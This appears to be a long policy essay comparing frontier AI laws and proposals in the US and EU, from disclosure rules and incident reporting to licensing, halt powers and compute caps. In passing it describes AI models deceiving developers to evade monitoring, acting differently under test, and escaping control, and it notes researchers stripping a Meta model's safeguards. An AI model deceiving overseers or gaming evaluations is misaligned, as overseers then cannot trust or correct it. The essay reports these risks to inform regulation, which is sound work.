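A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them, reduces the risks, protects its models from theft and decides whether to use a model internally. It must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

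Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that California had no right to a report.

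New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which began at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Both laws use thresholds of 10^26 operations, $500 million in revenue, and harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

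From 1 January 2027, a New York law will also require large developers to publish a framework and transparency reports. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Neither state requires an outside audit, so officials will mostly learn whether a company follows its framework from the company itself or from its employees. California protects employees who report certain dangers.

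### Enforcement and transparency so far

The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. On that date Brussels became the world's top AI regulator, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and it can fine developers that do not comply. Stan reports that the unit responsible had 36 people.

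The Office sent its first requests for information later that month, on 24 or 29 August depending on the account. A request for information is an early step and does not mean that the Office suspects a violation, but it shows that the Office was willing to use its powers within weeks of receiving them. New York City's consumer department, by contrast, waited for complaints and received very few. Thirty-six people may be enough to read the reports of a dozen developers, but they would struggle to repeat many of the tests, since a single study like the one with 80 volunteers takes months.

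The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides some evidence of how much companies disclose voluntarily. This annual scorecard by academic researchers gives each developer up to 100 points for publishing information about its data, computation, model, safeguards and users. In the 2025 edition, published that December, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about training data, computation and what happened after a model's release.

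Scores fell partly because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies they had not scored before. Most of the points have little to do with catastrophe, so IBM's 95 does not show that its models are especially safe. But the scores are evidence against the idea that companies will become more open voluntarily. The researchers collected them before SB 53 took effect, so a later edition should give some indication of whether the law has helped.

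### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft includes incident reports, whistleblower protection, independent verification and a three-year block on certain state laws, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington research group. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the block on state laws made it harmful overall.

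Seven weeks later the sponsors reworked the core of the draft and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. According to Capitol Releases, which archives congressional press statements, the sponsors had narrowed the bill's effect on state laws. They revised the bill again in November.

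The bill as introduced has three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, one that has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a federal licence. In a statement, Jay Obernolte's office defended using spending to decide who is covered, saying it spares smaller companies unnecessary red tape.

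An auditor checks whether the developer did what its framework promised, while an assessor judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Neither California nor New York requires an outsider to make that judgment. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), assessors must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first. The government can revoke an assessor's licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. This gives assessors a reason to be strict with the companies that pay them.

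Their benchmark is less strict. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when assessing safety rules, so an assessor using that figure would put the expected loss at 100 deaths, or $1.3 billion. The model would pass if it was expected to bring the economy $5 billion in benefits. The benchmark therefore permits more danger from more useful models, though an assessor could choose a method that gives more weight to very large disasters.

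The bill's definition of an incident is much broader than California's. It covers any loss of control and any unauthorised access to a model's parameters, whether or not someone is injured. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack within 72 hours, but the report would have been confidential. State attorneys general could ask to receive such reports, while Congress and the President would get anonymised totals once a year, from 2028. Officials would no longer have faced the secrecy that the sponsors complained of, but the public would still have depended on OpenAI to announce what had happened.

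| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Above 10^25 operations (presumption) | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Harm covered | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
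| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside review | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Not required | Not required | Annual audit; assessment every six months for the largest developers |
| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Before Congress |

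*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post about the bill, describes it as mainly a visibility bill backed by a strong enforcement power. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding. An assessor who concludes that a model poses such a risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

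Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI developers, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but wanted further changes, according to a statement archived by Capitol Releases. Under the bill, the government would have 180 days to write rules for licensing assessors, and the largest developers would then have to hire an assessor within a year of the first suitable licence being issued. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those developers might not need an assessor until the second half of 2028.

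### The other federal proposals

Senate negotiators are considering giving the government a stronger power to intervene. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would impose a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September the senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, exists as an outline.

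Anthropic, one of the companies that all these bills would cover, has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

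The House, Senate and Anthropic drafts all include some way to stop a model. The important difference is whether the model stays available during litigation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act first and defend the order afterwards, and the Senate draft appears to work the same way. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until a judge is persuaded to stop it. If a model is already helping someone grow a virus, a few weeks of litigation could matter more than anything in the published framework.

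### Describing a danger without removing it

Critics object that a disclosure law makes a company describe a danger but doesn't stop it from creating one. Suppose a Californian developer finds that its model raises novices' success rate from 10% to 35%. If its framework permits release at that level, it can publish the result, sell the model and still comply with SB 53. If the framework forbids release, the developer can change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. The state can punish the developer for lying or breaking its own rules, but SB 53 gives officials no power to object that the rules are too weak.

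New York's amendments strengthen the objection. The state's legislators had voted to ban unreasonably dangerous releases, but the final law dropped the ban and kept the paperwork requirements. Hacker and colleagues describe earlier scholars' similar complaint about the EU rules. Those scholars fear "risk theatre", an appearance of control that leaves the important decisions about risk unsettled.

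EU law offers a fairly good reply, because Article 55 requires mitigation as well as assessment. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The documents give officials the evidence they need to use these powers. It is unclear whether officials would recall a popular model based on a disputed experiment, since they have not yet faced that decision.

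Defenders of the American state laws rely more on the effect of publicity. Gender Shades is their best precedent, because all three companies in the first audit greatly reduced their errors after the results were published. But those companies were fixing a fault that no customer wanted. A model's knowledge of virology is valuable to honest researchers, so a developer that restricts it may lose business to one that doesn't. Publicity failed in New York City, where many employers found it safer to publish nothing. A frontier developer can't do that as easily, but it can write vaguely and redact details. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Some of these are necessary, since a full account of how a model helps to make a virus would be dangerous.

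A published warning can also help people other than regulators. A company that buys AI services can ask why one supplier's limits are looser than another's. A court may find it easier to hold a developer negligent if the developer's own report described the danger beforehand, although such a lawsuit would come after the disaster.

The reply that best fits the original argument is that disclosure is a first stage. Officials would collect reports for a few years, learn which measurements predict harm and then set limits. This requires comparable reports, but each developer currently chooses its own tests and thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a federal blueprint that OpenAI published. The blueprint includes severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits, but these all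 depend on methods that do not yet exist, and it leaves out the steps that must come first. It also gives its evaluator no power to block a release.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes some of the missing steps. Because the market for private auditors is undeveloped, it proposes that the government do the checking itself at first and hand work to approved private firms later. It also calls for a defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause the release of a model that breaks clear standards or poses a substantial risk to public safety. The FRONTIER Act falls short on both points because it relies on private assessors from the start and its power to stop a model applies only when a catastrophe is imminent.

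Even good evidence leads to limits only if legislators decide to impose them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but it specifies no test result or number of incidents that would oblige legislators to move from disclosure to limits. The Dutch government took years to respond to warnings about its benefits system. A legislature that intends disclosure as a first stage could include mandatory limits in the same statute, for instance by having them take effect on a fixed date unless it votes to postpone them.

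## The case that existential risk needs prior approval and hard limits

Some people think it is reckless to collect reports for several years before setting limits. They want developers to persuade a public authority that a powerful model is safe before training or releasing it, and they want governments to ban some models altogether. They mainly fear superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work and that people might be unable to control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, holds this view, as do some employees of leading AI companies. Since September 2026, this view has also had supporters in the US Congress, led by Senator Bernie Sanders.

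### The argument and its disputed premises

The argument that disclosure, audits and penalties can never be enough has four premises:

1. Extinction leaves nobody to compensate.
2. There is no second trial to learn from. Engineers make aircraft safer by studying crashes, but nobody could study an extinction.
3. A competitor's incentive to proceed survives disclosure. A company that publishes an alarming test result and pauses may lose its customers to one that publishes a similar result and carries on.
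4. One non-compliant developer can be enough. If nine companies hold back and a tenth builds an uncontrollable system, the caution of the nine saves nobody.

If all this is true, someone other than the developer must be able to refuse permission in advance, and the refusal must bind every developer in the world.

Both sides accept that lawsuits can't address extinction, since no one would be left to sue. They disagree about whether extinction is likely enough to justify prior approval and hard limits, and researchers in AI ethics mostly think it isn't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, cites a 2023 survey of researchers from the top AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people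 at every task. These estimates are guesses, but they show that the worry extends beyond a fringe.

People who favour starting with disclosure expect to learn from smaller failures, such as the Hugging Face hack. Scher and colleagues reply that the hardest problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Both could be right, because engineers can learn a lot about computer security from a hack, but studying a model too weak to seize control won't show them what a stronger one would do if it could.

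There is more agreement about incentives. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and complains that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. The companies themselves decide when that point has been reached, and they could answer that it has not.

Some people dispute the claim that one developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, and would rather strengthen society's defences, for example with better vaccines and more secure software. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, will take far fewer resources to carry out than to defend against. The claim is also awkward for supporters of prior approval, because it implies that a national licensing law cannot prevent catastrophe on its own.

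### Why rules for each use fall short

Two works of legal scholarship make a more moderate case for acting early. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) argues that regulators should approve AI systems before developers build and deploy them, even though it considers a large AI calamity unlikely and extinction even less likely. An IBM executive had told Congress to regulate only uses of AI, such as credit decisions and the screening of job applicants. Arbel, Tokson and Lin call this approach "myopic" for four reasons.

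Some dangers come with the technology itself, since a highly capable system that acts on its own is hard to predict wherever it runs. Legislators cannot write a law for each danger, because there are too many and new ones may appear that nobody thought to list. Developers also cannot make people use a general-purpose model as intended. Researchers at MIT spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train, and the altered model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus.

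If a retailer's hiring program contains another company's language model, an inspector applying a hiring law would check how the program ranks women. She would have no reason to ask whether the model can help someone grow a virus, and neither would inspectors of lending or medical software. Arbel and colleagues' point therefore holds for abilities that belong to the model rather than to any one use. They overstate it when they say that sorting people by historical data inherently discriminates, since the developer of the American hospital program greatly reduced its bias by changing what the program predicted.

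In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) finds three gaps in the American and European proposals of the time: general-purpose systems, deliberate misuse, and gradual damage to institutions such as elections. On misuse, he cites researchers who adapted a drug-discovery model and used it to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. The draft AI Act excluded systems built for scientific research, though such a model is just as dangerous in a research laboratory. The draft also let developers of general-purpose systems avoid the high-risk duties by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. The European Union later added a chapter on general-purpose models, which partly fills the first two gaps. The third is harder to fill because, in Kolt's view, the Act treats AI as a product that might injure individual consumers.

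Kolt also describes a problem for regulators called the Collingridge dilemma. The effects of a new technology are hard to foresee, and by the time they are obvious, too many people depend on the technology for governments to change it easily. A government that spends five years collecting reports may therefore learn what to ban only after much of the economy relies on it.

Kolt proposes five principles: anticipate large-scale harm, use varied tools that won't all fail together, choose methods that still work as AI spreads, keep testing new methods, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes. For example, officials could test a scheme that pays outsiders to find faults in high-risk systems by secretly planting some faults and seeing whether anyone finds them. Kolt does not conclude that governments should rely on licences.

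Both works rely on Cass Sunstein's account of the maximin rule, under which a regulator chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks the rule suits cases in which nobody can assign probabilities. Arbel and colleagues use it to justify precaution even when it means giving up large benefits. Kolt rejects the stricter idea that safety should override everything else, because it ignores what people lose by not using a technology. If a foreign developer could ignore an American licensing law and cause human extinction, the worst outcome is the same with or without the law. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer either option, and regulators must again ask how likely that outcome is.

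### Licensing and the burden of proof

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists three points at which a licence can be required: training a model, releasing its weights (its parameters), and giving customers access through the developer's servers. If approval is needed only for sales, a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without a licence, and the model might also be stolen.

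*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a licensing process modelled on the way American officials certify aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to exceed a computation threshold applies for permission to train. It predicts what the model will be able to do and sets out its safety and security measures.
2. During training, the regulator and the developer test interim versions. They agree on the requirements for the finished model and the experiments that would show it meets them.
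3. The developer runs the experiments. The regulator watches some and repeats others, ideally without saying in advance which ones.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document listing the permitted uses. Any other use is illegal.
5. Inspectors keep checking after release, and the regulator can suspend or revoke the certificate.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing prior approval in stages. Developers would at first only have to notify the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might have to wait for approval.

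Prior approval differs from disclosure laws mainly in who has to prove what. Take the developer whose safeguards reduced novices' success at a laboratory task to six out of 40, or 15%, when its limit was 20%. With so few volunteers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 30%, so nobody could prove that the model was over or under the limit. The model would therefore be released if the regulator had to prove that it exceeded the limit, but refused if the developer had to prove that it was under. To win its licence, the developer could repeat the test with about 250 volunteers using the model, which would be enough if the rate stayed at 15%.

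A bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 combines licensing with a ban. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work on advanced AI and get final approval from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Work on advanced AI would pause until the department had written its rules, and superintelligence would be permanently illegal. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. By contrast, a 2025 Senate bill reproduced on Congress.wiki would require developers to comply with a federal evaluation programme before deployment or pay at least $1 million a day.

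The ban depends on a loose definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day Sanders announced the plan, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which OpenAI's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The bill might therefore outlaw a product already on sale. It also bans "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people, which existing models have to some degree.

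The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won the November midterms, but it is unclear whether the party's moderates will support it, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). President Trump, who opposes such controls, could also veto it.

### The power to halt

Even a careful licensing office will sometimes approve a model it should have rejected, so most of these proposals also let officials stop a model, as the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would. This power is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. In an OpenAI experiment to train a language model to write text that people rated highly, a programming error reversed the scores, and the model learned to write the text that people rated worst. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

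That model was harmless, but Arbel and colleagues think regulators should treat such an event as a major accident. To stop a dangerous run at three in the morning, a regulator would need automatic alarms, a person on duty with the authority to act, and a way to cut off the computers.

The licensing proposals treat the release of a model's weights as a separate decision because officials can't do much about the model once thousands of people have downloaded them. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, officials can order the developer to switch it off.

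### Lessons from drugs and nuclear power

American drug approval began after a mass poisoning in 1937, when the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid version of a common strep medicine, having checked only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, many of them children. *Certified Safe* recounts how Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration had only 60 days to refuse, and if it missed the deadline, the company could sell the drug. After the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962 and also required trials of effectiveness.

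Placing the burden of proof on the company, as drug regulation does, would also work well for AI. In both industries, the company knows far more about its product than the government does, and it will produce better evidence if it needs that evidence to sell the product. The regulator's job would also be easier in AI because there are few frontier developers.

Drug testing carries over less well to AI. A drug trial exposes a limited number of patients to a substance that cannot detect that it is being tested. An AI model might behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The company had fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators found out in 2015 when an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions. Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, but a model could learn to behave differently under test even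 if its developers never intended it to.

A manufacturer can also recall a bad drug. Inspectors recovered the remaining 234 gallons of Massengill's medicine, but they could not have retrieved every copy of an AI model once people around the world had downloaded it.

Nuclear licensing is a closer parallel to AI in the scale of the possible disaster and the timing of approval, since an operator needs a safety case to build a plant as well as to run it. But nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail and what happens when it does. AI developers can't make comparable estimates, because a model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from a design that engineers can inspect part by part.

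Both precedents also pose a problem for supporters of prior approval, because regulators improved their rules by studying poisonings, crashes and reactor accidents. If there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe, as those supporters argue, an AI licensing office could not learn this way and would have to get its most important decisions right the first time.

Nuclear inspectors can track uranium, which is scarce and hard to process. AI inspectors could partly share this advantage by tracking specialised chips, the nearest equivalent, which are expensive and come from a small number of factories. The most ambitious proposals therefore focus on chips.

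### Limits on computation and a treaty to verify them

The simplest way to limit computing power is to stop adding to it. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. That would slow the growth of computing power in the United States but leave existing chips in use. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training any system above an agreed amount of computation.

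MIRI's 2025 draft works out in more detail how governments could verify a cap. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The draft has two thresholds. The last column of the table assumes that a developer has 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second:

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 chips |
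|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | More than two years |

The ban begins at a tenth of the training compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

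Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the machines to check whether they were running an existing model or training a new one. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

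The draft's most contentious feature is a ban on some research. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 today, and nobody would need permission for it. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

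A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then unspecified measures to disrupt its project. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a years-long record of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for this agreement, and that it would mean losing useful technology and America's lead, and could expose secrets. They suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

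### Objections and replies

A licensing office needs a way to tell whether a model is safe, and there is no agreed test. *Certified Safe* lists writing the requirements and showing that a model meets them among the deepest obstacles to its own plan. One reply is that a developer who can't show its model is safe shouldn't release it. That is consistent, but it turns the licence into a ban on any model powerful enough to worry about. MIRI accepts this. Scher and colleagues say that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values, so they want a halt rather than a licence. People who support licensing because they expect useful models to pass therefore want something quite different from a halt.

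Critics also fear the power these measures would give governments. Officials who track chips, monitor training and question researchers could use the same tools against political opponents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose narrow legal powers and joint international control. They add that without an agreement, as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. This concern applies only if someone could control it, which MIRI doubts. For readers who don't expect superintelligence soon, the surveillance would be a certain drawback with only a speculative benefit.

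Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they supervise. In 2014 Boeing persuaded American aviation officials to exempt the 737 MAX from one of their requirements, and it hid what it knew about unsafe systems during certification. Two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. Kolt quotes the economist Jón Daníelsson's warning that a single powerful regulator comes to share the goals of established companies. He suggests having several regulators, or private auditors who compete for work under goals set by the government. But competition could make oversight worse if developers can choose the most lenient auditor.

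National limits may not stop foreign developers. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and promised to keep America ahead of China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Arbel and colleagues still see room for American rules, because advanced research is concentrated in a few countries and a domestic law would show other governments that the United States was serious. A national licence could also keep American companies from selling a model that helps people make viruses. But six months is not much protection against superintelligence built elsewhere. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, declined to endorse the Sanders bill, and Roll Call quotes its chief executive as calling for "a more measured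 approach".

The harm from delay is easier to quantify. Suppose approval held up medical advances by a year, and those advances would have saved a million lives in that time. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives, on average, as it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 8,000. Anyone who takes a 10% risk of extinction seriously will think that reduction easy to achieve, while someone who puts the whole risk at one in a million will think a year's delay could never be worth it.

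Arbel and colleagues reply that regulation need not stop all AI, that people will keep innovating without superintelligence, and that a later generation can decide to speed up. They would also relax the rules in an emergency, such as an approaching asteroid. But patients who die during the delay can't benefit from a later change of policy. Kolt also warns that heavy restrictions could slow the development of tools that make AI safer. Whether a year's delay reduces the risk depends on what researchers achieve in that year and whether developers elsewhere also stop.

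## The case for fewer AI-specific laws

Donald Trump and two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, oppose licences for powerful AI models, but for largely different reasons. Trump's administration argues that AI rules, especially those on bias, burden companies and push them to distort accurate results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for existing institutions to cope. They support rules on incident reporting and whistleblowers, and object mainly to limits on who may build a model.

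### Disparate impact and the 2025 orders

In April 2025 Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order against disparate-impact liability. He argued that this liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' results differ, so businesses protect themselves by balancing their workforce by race or sex, which he also regards as discrimination.

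Trump exaggerated the legal danger, because a claimant must identify the practice that causes the disparity, and an employer can defend a practice that the job requires. The worry about incentives is more reasonable. The retailer whose program had an impact ratio of 0.70 could pay experts to show that its criteria predict good work, or it could quietly advance six more women and reach 0.80. Advancing the women is cheaper, but choosing them because of their sex would be disparate treatment.

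The order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. It gave the attorney general and the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, 45 days to review pending cases. It also asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact. A president cannot repeal a statute, so Derek Mobley and other rejected applicants can still sue.

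Trump applied the argument to AI that December, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He objected that 50 sets of state rules are hard for start-ups to follow, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that state laws increasingly require companies to build ideological bias into their models. His example of such bias was Colorado's 2024 act, which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results". The order did not strike down any state law, but it directed federal officials to take several steps against them:

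- The Justice Department would set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws, including any that make models alter truthful outputs or make companies disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution.
- States on that list would lose some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard that displaces state ones.
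- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would explain when a state law on AI outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

The disclosure clause covers more than bias, and officials could try to use it against California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. Despite this threat, states kept legislating, and Levy reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that six months later their lawmakers had retreated from broad bias rules but were pursuing narrower laws on children's use of chatbots, AI at work and the prevention of catastrophes.

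### The FTC's accuracy proposal

The FTC issued its statement as a proposal on 1 July 2026, nearly four months after Trump's deadline, according to the law firm Steptoe. The FTC reasons that people expect AI systems to be objective and accurate, so a company that secretly steers its system towards an ideological goal deceives them. In its view, the federal ban on deception would override a state law that requires such steering, because the two would conflict. The FTC used Colorado's act as its example, although the state had since revised it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The agency took comments until 31 July and does not appear to have adopted a final version.

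This theory works only if the developer keeps its corrections secret. A developer that told its customers it had tested a hiring program for bias and corrected the faults would not be deceiving anyone, so it could obey both laws.

It also assumes that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* calls this false. The American hospital program supports the Center's view, because its developer reduced the bias by having it predict illness, which was what hospitals wanted to know. COMPAS supports the FTC's view better, because equalising its false positive rates could have meant treating the same score differently depending on a person's race. A law that required equal error rates could have the effect Trump describes. Colorado's 2024 act covered only "unlawful" differences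 in treatment or impact, so it did not require equal error rates.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations want the FTC to drop the proposal (*AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200*, 2026). The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the First Amendment bars the FTC from judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the agency cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place. The free-speech argument is awkward for the administration because, if a model's output is protected speech, federal review of its accuracy is as objectionable as state review of its fairness.

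### xAI's suit against Colorado

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 act before it took effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) relies on four parts of the Constitution:

- **Free speech.** xAI argues that it makes editorial judgements when it chooses training data, writes a model's standing instructions and filters its answers. A state that makes it change those choices is compelling it to speak.
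- **Interstate commerce.** The act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. It could therefore apply to a doctor's office in another state that used Grok, a Californian product, to treat a visitor from Denver.
- **Due process.** xAI calls terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" too vague for a law with penalties of $20,000 per violation.
- **Equal protection.** The act exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argues that Colorado was banning discrimination it disliked and permitting discrimination it favoured.

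Some of xAI's evidence is weak. To show that rival models have built-in values, it cites a test in which they recommended walking to a petrol station 100 feet away to get fuel for a car. xAI suspects "eco-bias", but the models more probably failed to account for the need to take the car to the station.

The speech claim is more convincing for a chatbot's essay on racial justice than for a score that helps an employer reject someone. A refusal to hire is conduct, even though the employer communicates it in words. xAI's best answer is that Grok both writes essays and scores applicants, so retraining it to score applicants differently could also change its essays. But a developer can often adjust a hiring product through its instructions, without changing the underlying model.

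The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April, objecting to the diversity exemption and to the duty to prevent unintentional disparities. Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. The parties had jointly asked for the pause, so he did not rule on whether the law was constitutional. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also covers any replacement that legislators passed in the same session, so it applies to the act that starts on 1 January 2027.

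Under the order, xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days of Colorado adopting its final rules, so by 28 January if the state adopts them on 31 December. xAI had not filed the request by mid-November. Weiser may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the judge rules on the request. The order does not limit this protection to xAI, so, read literally, a company that ignores the new act during the act's first months may never face a state penalty.

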